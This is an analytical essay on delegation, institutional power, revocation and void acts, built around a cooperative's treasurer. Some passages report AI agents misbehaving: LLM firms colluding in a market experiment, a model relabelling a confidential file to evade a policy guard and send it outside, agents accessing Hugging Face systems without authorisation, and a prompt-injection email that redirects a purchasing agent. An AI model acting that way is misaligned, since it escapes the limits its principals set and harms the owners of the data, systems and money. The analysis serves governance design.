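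The researchers measured collusion by comparing concentration and specialisation in each run with their values at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an even split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how much a firm's output differs between the two products, relative to its average output. They assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far both measures exceeded equilibrium. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against itself and the other two, in 90 runs per regime.

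| Measure | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation (higher firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institutional regime had the lowest mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition helped in only some pairings, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, it colluded more with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93). With each pairing as one observation, the test gave p = 0.031, the smallest value it can give with six pairs.

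The firms did not comply immediately. Across the 90 institutional runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs had at least one enforcement action. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 suspension requests because the firms had not yet reached the required streak of suspicious rounds. The manifest thus limits the Controller's power as well as the firms' conduct.

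Two features of the design make the size of the effect hard to interpret. First, the Oracle punishes concentration and specialisation, which also serve as outcome measures, and the notices advise firms to diversify. On Lin and colleagues' numbers, two firms that each made 30 units of both products would charge the monopoly price of 70 and earn 1,500 each, more than in equilibrium, yet the run would count as tier 0. The Oracle might detect that their quantities stayed close together, but the reported tiers would not show it. The researchers warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Second, the institutional firms received fresh feedback every round, unlike the constitutional firms, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

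Even a perfectly measured fall in collusion would be evidence about compliance, not about who was entitled to make the rules. The researchers wrote the manifest, and the firms had no part in adopting it. A cryptographic fingerprint and a log let an auditor check that the Controller applied only this manifest, but not who was entitled to issue it. Like the 1996 logic, the Oracle and Controller do not rank one author's rules above another's. If firm 1 had written a manifest that fined firm 2 for making product A, high enough fines would still make obedience firm 2's best choice.

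## How is authority passed from one agent to another?

To find out who was entitled to issue an order or a manifest, an auditor has to work back from the agent that acted to whoever let it act, and there may be several hand-overs in between. People call nearly all of these delegation, although the word covers at least four different acts. In the cooperative, the treasurer could:

- hand over a task, by asking another member to collect the miller's invoices, which gives him work to do but no effect to his signature;
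- grant a permission, by letting him read bank statements that he was previously forbidden to open;
- grant a power, by appointing him deputy under a rule that a deputy's signature counts as a payment by the cooperative;
- grant the power to grant powers, by letting him appoint deputies of his own.

Granting a permission or a power changes somebody's position under the rules, so it works only if the treasurer has the power to make that change. A person can have the power to appoint signatories without being able to sign. For example, the seven members together choose the treasurer, but an ordinary member's signature on a payment order has no effect. Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, in *Constrained Delegation*, note that earlier accounts of delegation made it hard to separate managing resources from having access to them. Their model separates the two by restricting the shapes a chain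 of delegations can take.

Boella and van der Torre use "delegation of power" to mean a counts-as rule, under which an agent's act produces an institutional fact, combined with a goal of the normative system that this fact be established. Suppose sacks of flour on the doorstep count as a delivery only once the storekeeper has signed for them, and the members want her to sign when the sacks are there. The members have then delegated a power to her. If they gave her signature this effect but had no wish for her to use it, she would have only the power. If they wanted her to deal with deliveries but her signature had no effect, she would have only a task.

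The members can adopt one general counts-as rule about deputies' signatures, so they don't need a new rule for each appointment. Being a deputy is then a fluent, which an appointment starts and a dismissal ends. The model by Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles goes further by letting powers create, delete or modify other powers as well as norms. The members' meeting could have the power to add "deputy" to the list of mandators for payments, or to lower the largest payment they can make. The drafter then has to say which other powers each power can alter, because a treasurer who can modify every power over payments can also raise her own limit.

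### Who answers for what the delegate does?

A treasurer who delegates an order stays responsible for it, on the account that Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, give. They write S_x A for "agent x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A" and T_x α for "x is responsible for the performance of action α", whoever performs it. If t is the treasurer and a is her agent, S_t T_a(order) means that she is responsible for the agent's being responsible for placing the order. Two conclusions follow:

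- T_a(order): the agent is responsible for the order.
- T_t(order): the treasurer is responsible for it too.

The second conclusion depends on an axiom that Brian Chellas took from a legal maxim, roughly that whoever acts through another has acted himself. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff could not accept this axiom because their logic of action requires every combination of the agents' choices to be possible. One agent can therefore never settle what another chooses, so S_x S_y A is never true when x and y are different agents.

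The axiom is harder to apply when the delegate acts later and does something unexpected. Norman and Reed imagine a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, after which the patient murders his family. They suppose that the murders are possible exactly when it is possible for the patient to be at home. Their axiom for later acts makes the consultant responsible for the possibility of the murders. They also consider a stronger axiom, under which the consultant could be responsible for the murders themselves, but reject it for many social systems, including legal ones. If the treasurer's agent buys flour from a swindler, the weaker axiom makes the treasurer responsible for making the purchase possible. Whether she was negligent depends on what she could have foreseen.

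Norman and Reed also distinguish instructions that every member of a group must carry out ("All of you stand up!") from those that any one of them can satisfy ("Someone shut the door!"). "Flip the switch!" is more difficult, since a second flip undoes the first. A treasurer who tells two agents to pay the miller has the same problem, because the miller may be paid twice. An order passed down a hierarchy is a new instruction at each step. In their example, a chief executive tells the heads of department to cut costs by 10 per cent. A head who then instructs her staff is doing more than passing on the chief executive's order, though she can cite it as her reason.

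None of these formulas determines whether the agent's order counts as a payment. The treasurer could be responsible for an order that has no institutional effect.

### "Speaks for"

Computer security researchers had a calculus for the institutional side of delegation before Jones and Sergot published theirs. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, wanted a server to be able to work out whether to obey a request that reaches it through other machines. Their agents are called principals, and a principal can be a user, a machine, a group or a cryptographic key. The calculus has these main expressions:

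- "A says s": A makes the statement s, which may be a command or a claim.
- "A controls s": if A says s, then s. The server trusts A about s, and obeys A if s is a command.
- "A speaks for B": whatever A says, B says too.
- "A quoting B says s": A says that B says s.
- "A for B": A acting on B's behalf, with evidence that B has delegated to A.

A key "speaks for" its owner, meaning that a message signed with the treasurer's key counts as the treasurer's statement. A member speaks for a group in the same way. If the treasurer let her purchasing agent speak for her, the bank would treat everything the agent says as coming from her, so the agent would have all her powers. A request made in the form "A for B" instead shows the bank both who is acting and for whom. The bank can then trust "the purchasing agent for the treasurer" for small orders only, or refuse requests from a machine it knows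 to be compromised, even when a user has delegated to that machine.

Abadi and colleagues express delegation by defining "A serves B" to mean that A quoting B speaks for "A for B". When this holds, the server treats A's quotations of B as properly authorised.

Suppose the treasurer, t, delegates to the purchasing agent, a, which delegates to a specialised flour agent, b. The flour agent asks the bank to pay the miller 90 euros, which the table calls "pay".

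| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t says that a serves t | The treasurer's certificate |
| 2 | a serves t | Line 1, and the bank trusts t about who serves t |
| 3 | a, quoting t, says that b serves (a for t) | The purchasing agent's certificate |
| 4 | (a for t) says that b serves (a for t) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | b serves (a for t) | Line 4, and the bank trusts (a for t) about who serves it |
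| 6 | b, quoting (a for t), says pay | The flour agent's request |
| 7 | b for (a for t) says pay | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | pay | Line 7, and the bank's list for this payment includes b for (a for t) |

The derivation relies on the bank's trust in lines 2, 5 and 8, so the certificates alone would not get the miller paid. Abadi and colleagues do not assume that every principal can decide who speaks for it. If a group could, any member could add others, and one member of the cooperative could admit the miller without a vote.

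The position of the brackets also changes the meaning. In "b for (a for t)", the flour agent acts for an agent that has shown a delegation from the treasurer. In "(b for a) for t", the flour agent's part need not include any check that the treasurer delegated to the purchasing agent, or even that there is a treasurer. The calculus lets a server infer the second expression from the first, but not the reverse.

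Abadi and colleagues define "controls" with the ordinary "if" that Jones and Sergot rejected for powers, so a member who never asks for a payment "controls" payments in this sense. The formula should therefore not be read as a definition of institutional power, although it resembles one because it lets a principal make something true by saying it. The definition does little harm to a server that grants requests only from principals it can prove it trusts. The calculus also has no separate notion of permission, and neither does most access-control software.

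No program can decide every question in the full calculus. Abadi and colleagues therefore restrict what a server's list can contain, and report that a prototype of the restricted version runs fast enough. In that version, an entry matches only requests with the same number of links, unless the entry explicitly allows repetition. A bank that lists "a for t" but nothing longer will refuse the flour agent.

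### A chain with a limit of 200 euros

Abadi and colleagues leave time out of the logic and limit a delegate's powers mainly through roles. The treasurer could delegate as "small buyer", a role to which the bank grants only small payments, and an agent acting for her in that role cannot recover her full powers by itself. A working system usually needs more detail. Suppose the members have adopted a rule that lets the treasurer appoint software agents, and that each certificate contains the following limits.

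| Who appoints whom | Largest order | Goods | Further appointments in the chain | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer appoints purchasing agent | 200 euros | Baking supplies | One | Friday, 18:00 |
| Purchasing agent appoints flour agent | 150 euros | Flour | None | Thursday, 18:00 |

On Wednesday morning the flour agent orders flour for 90 euros. The bank checks both signatures, compares the order with both sets of limits, and confirms that neither certificate has expired and that the treasurer allowed a further appointment. It then makes the payment.

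A 180-euro order from the flour agent fails, even though the purchasing agent could have placed it. If the flour agent appoints a third agent, any order from that agent fails, whatever the amount, because it exceeds the permitted delegation depth. An order at noon on Friday also fails because the flour agent's certificate expired on Thursday evening.

The bank has to compare each certificate with the ones above it as well as with the order. Suppose the purchasing agent had written 250 euros on the flour agent's certificate. A bank that read only this certificate would accept an order for 220 euros, which is more than the treasurer authorized for anybody. The bank could reject the whole certificate as defective, or treat the limit as 200 euros and accept orders up to that amount. The treasurer would presumably prefer the flour to arrive, but a certificate that exceeds its issuer's limits may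 mean that something has gone wrong with the purchasing agent.

"A limit of 200 euros" is also ambiguous. The table applies it to each order, so the flour agent could place ten orders of 90 euros in a day and pass every check. If the treasurer meant 200 euros overall, the bank has to keep a running total that includes the orders of every agent below the purchasing agent, since the purchasing agent could issue the same certificate to five others. Checking each chain separately would not show whether the chains together had exceeded the budget.

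A depth limit also does not restrict who appears in the chain. The members may want a person to make every appointment, with software only at the end, or may want one agent to manage appointments without buying anything. Controlling the shape of chains, as Bandmann and colleagues propose, suits such cases better. A manager who cannot buy flour may properly appoint somebody who can, so "nobody can grant more than she has" is too crude as a general rule. The limits have to apply to what she can confer, and may differ from the limits on what she can do herself.

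### Revoking the first link

At 15:00 on Wednesday the treasurer revokes the purchasing agent's certificate. The flour agent holds a certificate that the purchasing agent issued, which runs until Thursday evening. Whether it is still valid depends on the revocation policy. Under a cascading policy, it becomes invalid when the purchasing agent's certificate is revoked. Under a time-of-issue policy, it remains valid because the purchasing agent had the power to issue it at the time. A third policy treats the revoked certificate as though it had never existed.

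| Order | Cascading | Time of issue | Retroactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour agent, Wednesday 14:00 | Payment | Payment | No payment |
| Purchasing agent, Wednesday 16:00 | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| Flour agent, Wednesday 16:00 | No payment | Payment | No payment |
| Flour agent, Thursday 19:00 | No payment | No payment | No payment |

Each policy suits a different reason for revoking. When a manager retires, the people she hired keep their jobs. Similarly, if the purchasing agent has finished its work, the flour agent can be left to finish its own. If the treasurer has found that the purchasing agent appoints agents carelessly, she will want its appointments to end. If a thief had the purchasing agent's key all along, she may also want to undo the earlier orders, but then the miller, who delivered flour on the strength of a valid certificate, bears the loss. A designer who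 does not know in advance why a treasurer will revoke could let her choose the policy at that time.

Researchers on access control classify revocations by how far they propagate down a chain, by their dominance, and by their resilience. Dominance is whether a revocation also cancels other people's grants of the same power to the same agent. If the treasurer and her deputy have both appointed the purchasing agent, the treasurer's revocation may cancel only her own appointment or the deputy's as well. Resilience is whether a revocation also blocks later grants. Deleting the agent's certificate leaves the deputy free to issue a new one, while a standing prohibition on the agent would block it.

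A bank can also fail to learn of a revocation. Abadi and colleagues point out that a principal in a distributed system can generally prove that it belongs to a group but not that it does not, and that a requester cannot be expected to supply evidence against itself. Similarly, the purchasing agent has no reason to include notice of its dismissal with an order. The bank has to look for the notice itself or accept only recently issued certificates.

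Abadi and colleagues combine long-lived and short-lived certificates. A user's certificate lasts for many hours, so that the user doesn't have to renew a delegation every few minutes, but it works only with a temporary key held by the workstation where the user logged in. When the user leaves, the workstation deletes the key. The certificate remains formally valid, but nobody can use it once the short-lived credentials made with the key expire. This protects against someone who takes over the workstation later in the day, but not against an already subverted purchasing agent, which could keep the key.

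### Agents that find the gap

The bank that reads only the last certificate has a close equivalent in systems of AI agents. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested what language models do when a check on their actions relies on the wrong record. A model plans a task for an organisation called Alpha, using a confidential file. It can give the task to a specialist within Alpha (the internal route) or to one at another organisation, Beta (the external route). The originating rule forbids sending the file to Beta unless somebody approves the transfer or the rules authorise a sanitised version. Across the experiment's pressure levels, the value of the internal route falls from 10 to 2, while the external route stays at 10 and the approved external route at 9.

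In some scenarios, an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, makes the locally visible policy permit a transfer that the originating rule still forbids. The "local guard" checks the visible policy, and the "provenance guard" checks the originating rule and any event that legitimately changed it. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) ran 384 episodes under each of six regimes.

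| Regime | Forbidden transfers | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule and original permission in the prompt | 7 | 359 |
| Local guard | 22 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 367 |

All 22 transfers under the local guard happened in the 96 episodes with the trap. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 made the other four. In one run that X describes, the DeepSeek model identified that the policy blocked the external route, relabelled the file, and then delegated to Beta, although its instructions did not suggest looking for a loophole.

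The provenance guard let through no forbidden transfers, but this result is less informative than it looks because the experiment uses the guard's own originating rule to decide which transfers are forbidden. Some models readily used the gap when there was one, which is more informative. Under the provenance guard, models still attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these they completed the task properly after the guard stopped them. Under the detailed prompt they attempted none, which is impressive for a prompt. But adding the original permission to the prompt gave 7 transfers instead of fewer, so I would not rely on wording alone.

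The experiment covers only one hand-over, because only the planning model makes decisions and the episode ends as soon as it delegates to a capable specialist. It therefore doesn't test whether limits survive a chain like the treasurer's. X also cites security research from 2026 in which agents' authorisation is lost or "laundered" as they combine tools and delegate to one another. As with the bank, a guard should trace a permission back to whoever could grant it, and accept a change along the way only if the institution recognises that change as one that alters authority.

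### What passes every check

A check on the whole chain catches forged certificates, orders above any link's limit, appointments that nobody allowed, expired certificates and, if the notice has arrived, revoked ones. It does not catch an agent using a valid credential for a purpose nobody approved. For example, the flour agent might read an email from a new supplier with a hidden instruction to buy flour there at twice the usual price, and order 90 euros' worth on Wednesday. The check would accept the order because the goods, the amount, the depth of the chain and the date are all in order.

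Line 6 of the derivation in the calculus shows why this happens. There, the flour agent says that the purchasing agent, for the treasurer, says "pay". The treasurer herself has said only that the purchasing agent serves her, and the agents attribute "pay" to her. Abadi and colleagues remark that a delegate may first check that a request is reasonable, but the logic does not require this. The chain establishes that the flour agent was entitled to make the request on the treasurer's behalf, but not whether she would have wanted it.

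The treasurer could write narrower certificates that name the miller as the only supplier and set a maximum price per sack. This would stop the order in the example, but it would also stop the agent from buying elsewhere when the miller's oven-ready flour runs out. The bank also cannot check a limit such as "only what the bakery needs this week" from a certificate. For larger orders, she could require a joint signature, which the calculus represents as two principals making the same statement, so that the bank pays only if she and the agent both ask. The agent then saves her less work, and she may start to approve its requests without reading them.

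A stolen key passes the checks as well, just as the treasurer's stolen password did.

The chain also has to start from an assumption. In the calculus, the server assumes that a certain key belongs to the certification authority and that the authority is right about which key belongs to whom. The bank's record of who can act for the cooperative is also an assumption, which an employee may have entered after reading the minutes of an election. The bank could ask for proof that the election was valid, but the members' authority to hold it would then need support too, and this regress has to end in some first rule.

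## What happens when an agent acts without the power to do so?

Under Article 602 of the Italian Civil Code, a holographic will, which a person writes without a notary, must be handwritten, dated and signed. Someone who types the document instead commits no offence, but it is not a valid will. By contrast, a driver who breaks a speed limit has still driven fast, and may be fined.

In a passage that Grossi and Jones quote in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin writes that a person who fails to comply with a constitutive rule breaches no obligation, so the result is "nullity" rather than a sanction. A null or void act is an attempted institutional act that has no institutional effect, as when the ordinary member of the cooperative signed the payment slip.

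Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón at first took a rule that confers a legal power to be a special kind of permission, as Villa Rosas (2017) recounts in *Commanding and Defining*. On that theory, forbidding someone to use her power contradicts the rule that gave it to her, but lawyers see no contradiction there. The members' ban on the treasurer's large orders even presupposes her power, because without that power she could not make the payments they forbid.

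Some philosophers go further than Bulygin and hold that nobody can break a constitutive rule. Amedeo Conte argued that if a chess player moves a bishop along a file, the piece he is moving is no longer a bishop, so he cannot be breaking a rule about bishops. Wojciech Żełaniec replied that the other player would naturally call it an illegal move. Roversi (2019) argues that all constitutive rules can be broken, because they belong to systems that serve the purpose of a practice and because they prescribe how people should treat the things they create.

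The cooperative's online ballot suggests that we can keep most of Bulygin's contrast between nullity and sanction. When the miller, who is not a member, voted under his own name, his vote was void and nobody had reason to complain. If he had voted under a member's name, the vote would have been just as void, but the members could also have punished him by no longer buying his flour. Nullity and sanction are therefore different consequences, and one act can have both, so a designer has to specify them separately.

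### Void and voidable acts

In Artikis and colleagues' framework, every act is either valid or void, but legal systems don't divide acts so neatly. Contreras (2024), in *Validity and Invalidation*, describes defective acts such as a contract that a town council had no power to make, or a ruling by a judge who was never properly appointed. He observes that very many defective acts bind people anyway, sometimes because nobody notices the defect.

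A private person usually cannot ignore a defective act. She has to go to a body with the power to annul it, show that she is entitled to complain, and do so within the time limit. A court can then annul the act from the beginning or only for the future, or use its discretion to leave the act in place. Some courts can decline to apply an act but cannot annul it, and some statutes prevent any court from reviewing particular acts.

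Lawyers call an act voidable if it takes effect and remains in effect until somebody with the power to annul it does so. Suppose the cooperative's rules require at least four members at an election. On Monday, three members meet and elect a new treasurer, and on Tuesday she signs an order to pay the miller. Somebody notices the mistake on Friday. The table shows whether Tuesday's order counted as a payment, depending on how the rules treat the election and when one asks.

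| Status of the election | Asked on Wednesday | Asked on Saturday, after the members annul the election on Friday | Asked on Saturday, if nobody has objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | No | No | No |
| Voidable, with annulment for the future only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voidable, with retroactive annulment | Yes | No | Yes |

If the cooperative's payment to the miller is retroactively annulled between Wednesday and Saturday, an auditor who says on Wednesday that the cooperative has paid is right, and so is an auditor who says on Saturday that it never did. The plain Event Calculus cannot represent this because it has only one time for each fact. A program needs to record both the day a question is about and the day it is asked.

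Contreras argues that defective acts can bind because they are institutional facts, which exist if people recognise them, and that a community often has strong moral reasons to recognise them. The miller's delivery of flour in good faith is one such reason. His account seems to describe courts better than the rule that every defect makes an act void, but it is harder to program, because the members have to decide in advance which defects make an act void and who can object to the rest.

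### How an annulment reaches later acts

*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) extends the InstAL language to handle changes to the past. In its model, each rule has a name, and whether the rule is active is a fact that can change, like whether a ballot is open. A vote or a decree changes a rule only if another counts-as rule gives it that effect. Whenever somebody successfully changes a rule, the model starts a new version of the institution's history and recomputes it from the initial state. The older versions stay on record, but nobody can amend them.

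In one of their examples, a parliament and a monarch can both change rules, including with effect for the past.

| Time | What happens | Result in the new current version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament adopts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white | The rule is active |
| 2 | Somebody builds a fence | He has a duty to paint it (no new version is needed) |
| 3 | The monarch deactivates the rule by decree, as from time 1 | The rule never took effect, and there is no duty |
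| 4 | Parliament removes the monarch's power to deactivate rules, as from time 0 | The decree has no effect, and the duty is back |

Parliament did not mention fences at time 4, but the duty to paint them returns because the decree that cancelled it is no longer backed by a power. An owner who relied on the decree and left his fence unpainted turns out to have had a duty to paint it all along, which is a good reason for a legal system to make retroactive changes sparingly.

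A retroactive change can also undermine itself. Suppose parliament votes to remove, from time 0 onward, the rule that lets it remove rules. If the vote succeeded, parliament would never have had the power to remove the rule. To handle such cases, King and colleagues accept a history only if recomputing it with all its rule changes gives the same history. Among the histories that pass, they choose those in which the most rule changes succeed, giving priority to the earliest point where the histories differ. In this case the removal fails and the rule stays active.

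Whether an agent has a power can also depend on the effects of using it. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to make people criminals retroactively, and King and colleagues encode this as a condition on the British government's power to change tax rules. In their example, a British resident has a business partnership in Jersey. The original rule taxes him, and later amendments free him from tax for past years. The government then votes to repeal the latest amendment and restore the original rule, both retroactively. The repeal succeeds because it imposes no past duty on anybody, but the restoration is void because it would impose one. This leaves the country with no rule for taxing partnerships. A drafter who wants two changes to take effect only together has to write that into the rules.

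Annulment can also make void acts valid. Suppose the treasurer whom three members elected on Monday dismisses her deputy on Tuesday. The deputy rejects the dismissal and signs an order for oven parts on Wednesday, and the treasurer signs an order for flour on Thursday. On Friday the members annul the election retroactively. The treasurer now counts as never having held office, so her flour order is no longer a payment. Her dismissal of the deputy is also invalid, so the deputy's order for oven parts is a payment after all. The bank has probably paid for the flour and refused to pay for the oven parts. Governatori and Rotolo's later logic of rule change, as King and colleagues describe it, distinguishes annulment, which removes a rule completely, from abrogation, which removes only its immediate effects.

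### A void act can still change the world

Members can revise their institution's history as often as they like, but this does not return money the bank has already sent. If their program adds up only valid payments, it leaves out the thief's transfer of 600 euros, so the account holds 600 euros less than the total implies. The cooperative cannot use that money to pay a supplier, even though the transfer was void within the cooperative.

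Someone has to act to undo the loss. The bank might refund the money, or a court might order the thief to return it, though he may not have it. The members may also want a rule that a transfer made without power creates a duty to return the money, even though it isn't a payment. They therefore need one record of valid acts and another of what has happened. Many of the practical problems arise where the two differ.

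### Comparing abilities with powers

Marino and colleagues compare the two records systematically in their work on the bankrupt broker. They describe the physical side with a Petri net, whose marking, M, is the number of tokens in each place at a given moment. A transition can fire only if the places that lead into it hold enough tokens. The model also lists the agents who can fire each transition. An agent has the ability to perform a transition at M if it is on that transition's list and the transition can fire at M. A transition is realisable at M if some sequence of steps from M leads to a marking at which it can fire.

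Besides the broker and the owner of the goods, the example has a creditor to whom the broker owes money. There are five transitions:

- the owner instructs the broker to sell;
- the owner terminates the arrangement;
- the broker sells the goods;
- the creditor makes the broker bankrupt;
- the creditor seizes the goods.

The broker can sell only if the goods are in the shop, the owner has instructed him, and a token representing his mandate is still in place. Selling uses up the goods but not the mandate.

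The institutional side is a list, I, of current powers and duties, each attached to an agent and a transition. For example, pow(B, sell) is the broker's power to sell. A policy, written Π, consists of rules that add entries to the list or remove them when a transition fires. After transition t, the new list is

I′ = (I \ Deact(t)) ∪ Act(t)

where Deact(t) contains the entries that the policy removes and Act(t) those it adds. At the start, the owner has the power to instruct and to terminate, the broker has the power to sell, and the creditor has the power to bankrupt the broker. An instruction adds a duty to sell, and a sale removes it. Bankruptcy removes the broker's power to sell and gives the creditor the power to seize the goods. Termination also removes the broker's power.

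A governed net is the combination of the Petri net, the lists of agents, the policy and an initial marking. At any moment it is in a configuration (M, I), which consists of the marking and the list. Marino and colleagues define two properties that a configuration should have:

- Operational groundedness: for every power or duty on the list, there is a transition that it covers, that its holder can perform, and that is realisable.
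- Formal institutional legitimacy: whenever an agent is able to perform a transition, it holds a power that covers it.

They call a configuration aligned if it has both properties, and a governed net aligned if every configuration it can reach is aligned. The table shows the broker in several sequences. The termination row follows from the policy, while Marino and colleagues discuss the other mismatches.

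| Events so far | Is the broker able to sell? | Does he have the power to sell? | Does he have a duty to sell? | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner instructs | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| The owner instructs, the broker sells | No | Yes | No | Ungrounded power |
| The owner instructs, the creditor bankrupts the broker | Yes | No | Yes | Illegitimate ability |
| The owner instructs, the creditor bankrupts the broker and seizes the goods | No | No | Yes | Ungrounded duty |
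| The owner instructs, then terminates | No | No | Yes | Ungrounded duty |

The mismatches in the table come from the order of events, not from misconduct, and a designer can find them before anyone uses the system. The bankrupt broker has a duty to sell goods that he has no power to sell. An aligned net rules this out. If his duty is grounded, the net can reach a configuration in which he is able to sell, and because that configuration must also be legitimate, he has the power to sell there.

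In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without authorisation from either company. In Marino and colleagues' terms, the agents had the ability to access the systems but had not been granted the power to do so.

### Which side can a designer repair?

Marino and colleagues prove that a policy cannot change what agents are able to do. A policy only updates the list after each transition and never prevents one from firing, so every sequence of transitions that the Petri net allows is also possible in the governed net. Every sequence in the governed net is, by definition, also a sequence in the Petri net. The two therefore reach the same markings. Ability depends only on the marking, the net and the lists of agents, so no policy affects it.

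The theorem is about where a designer has to make each repair. Legitimacy and groundedness both have the form "if P, then Q", so the designer can repair a violation by making P false or Q true. For legitimacy, P is an ability and Q is a power. For groundedness, P is a power or duty and Q is a real possibility of acting on it.

| Mismatch | Repair by taking something away | Repair by adding something |
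|---|---|---|
| An ability that no power covers | Remove the ability, by changing the net | Grant the power, by changing the policy |
| A power or duty that its holder cannot act on | Remove the power or duty, by changing the policy | Make the act possible, by changing the net |

Marino and colleagues accept only repairs that take something away, unless the designer has an independent reason to add something. Otherwise the designer could remove the mismatch by giving the bankrupt broker back his power to sell, at the expense of the owner and the creditor.

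In the example, they propose that selling, termination and bankruptcy should each use up the mandate token, and that the owner should be able to give an instruction only while the token is there. The policy should also remove the broker's duty and all the initial powers after any of these events, while bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize. With these changes, every configuration is aligned. They also require a repair to preserve the outcomes the designer wants, so the repaired net must still allow a sale, a termination and a seizure. Without this condition, an empty net would count as a perfect repair because nobody can act in it.

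The theorem is simple but useful. A company that discovers a dismissed employee can still enter its database will not solve the problem by rewriting his job description. The theorem's advice on groundedness is more doubtful. If the cooperative's treasurer permanently loses her password, the recommended repair is to take away her power to sign, but the members would probably prefer to get her a new password. Marino and colleagues can allow a new password, but only as an addition that needs its own justification.

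The repair is also easier to draw in a diagram than to carry out. A designer can write a program so that bankruptcy deletes an access token, but in a shop somebody has to lock the door or collect the boxes, and the revised diagram is wrong until they do.

Formal legitimacy in this model requires a power to cover each ability, but it doesn't matter who grants the powers. If the thief wrote the policy and gave himself the power to empty the cooperative's account, his transfers would be formally legitimate. The model also doesn't represent permissions or prohibitions, so the treasurer's order for 1,400 euros would be formally legitimate too, because she has the power to sign it.

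The model also does not determine whether an act without power takes effect, as Marino and colleagues state. Their policy updates the list whenever a transition fires, whether or not the agent had the power. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the update removes his duty to sell, as though he had discharged it properly, but the model does not determine whether the buyer now owns the goods. Artikis and colleagues' programs do determine such outcomes. A designer would want both a check for mismatches before the system runs and a rule about void acts in case a mismatch still occurs.

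The model also assumes a single policy without conflicts. Groundedness guarantees only that an agent might be able to act at some point, so a duty can be grounded even if other agents will almost certainly prevent its holder from fulfilling it. Marino and colleagues leave efficient methods for checking large systems to future work.

### People wrongly in office

Cases are harder when the person without power occupies an office to which she has no right than when she is an outsider or has lost a power. Suppose nobody reads the minutes of Monday's defective election for half a year, and the treasurer signs an order every week. If all these orders are void, the miller has not been validly paid for six months of flour.

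American courts deal with this through the de facto officer doctrine. As the U.S. Supreme Court describes it in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), an act performed "under the color of official title" is valid even if the official's appointment or election later turns out to be legally deficient. The court in *United States v. Alexander* justified the doctrine by convenience, since nobody could do business with an official if they first had to investigate her claim to the office. Outsiders can therefore rely on her acts, and nobody can attack them by disputing her title in a case about something else.

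The doctrine has conditions. The court in *Alexander* distinguished an official with some semblance of right from a "mere intruder". In an older case about a North Carolina district judge who sat in South Carolina, the U.S. Supreme Court also assumed that there was an office for him to fill. Public acquiescence also matters. In *Troy Ice & Beverage Co. v. United States*, the court noted that the company had accepted an official's authority by asking for a review of his decision on other grounds before it questioned his title.

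The treasurer meets these conditions because the cooperative has an office of treasurer, a meeting elected her, and everybody treated her as the treasurer for half a year. The thief with her password does not meet them, because nobody elected him or accepted him as an officer.

In counts-as terms, the doctrine adds a rule with a weaker condition. The cooperative's own rule is that an order counts as a payment if a properly elected treasurer signs it. Under the added rule, an order also counts as a payment, as far as outsiders are concerned, if the person who signs it appears on reasonable grounds to be the treasurer. So a de facto officer has an institutional power, but it comes from her apparent title. If the courts had no such rule, she would have only de facto control of the office, like the thief.

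The de facto doctrine has limits. In *Ryder*, two civilian judges had sat on a court that reviewed Coast Guard convictions, although nobody with the constitutional power to appoint them had done so. A higher military court upheld Ryder's conviction on the ground that the judges' acts were valid de facto. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. The reasons for the doctrine fit his case badly. The miller relied on the treasurer's title when he delivered flour, but Ryder had not relied on his judges' title and was disputing their right to judge him.

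### When somebody seizes the institution itself

A defective act can even change a constitution. Contreras recalls that in 1962 Charles de Gaulle introduced direct election of the French president without following the amendment procedure in Article 89 of the constitution. The change stayed in place because a voidable act stands until somebody with the power to annul it does so, and the Constitutional Council, the obvious body to annul this one, declared that the matter was beyond its jurisdiction.

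In *General Theory of Law and State*, Hans Kelsen (1945) defines a revolution as any replacement of a legal order by means that the order itself does not provide for, whether a crowd or a few ministers carry it out. If people generally come to behave as the new order requires, that order is valid and the revolutionaries' conduct counts as founding it. If the revolution fails, the old order remains in force and the same conduct is treason under it. Many old statutes may survive a successful revolution, but they now owe their validity to the new order, which has adopted them. Kelsen rests each order on a presupposed first rule, the basic norm.

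Suppose u stages a small coup in the cooperative one night, taking over the office, changing the locks and passwords, and announcing new rules, n, under which whoever controls the office counts as the treasurer. The old rules, c, still require an election.

| Question | Under the old rules, c | Under the new rules, n |
|---|---|---|
| Does taking over the office make u treasurer? | No | Yes |
| Is an order that u signs a payment by the cooperative? | No | Yes |
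| Is an order that the elected treasurer signs a payment? | Yes | No |
| Do the members have the power to dismiss u? | There is nothing to dismiss him from | Only if n gives them that power |

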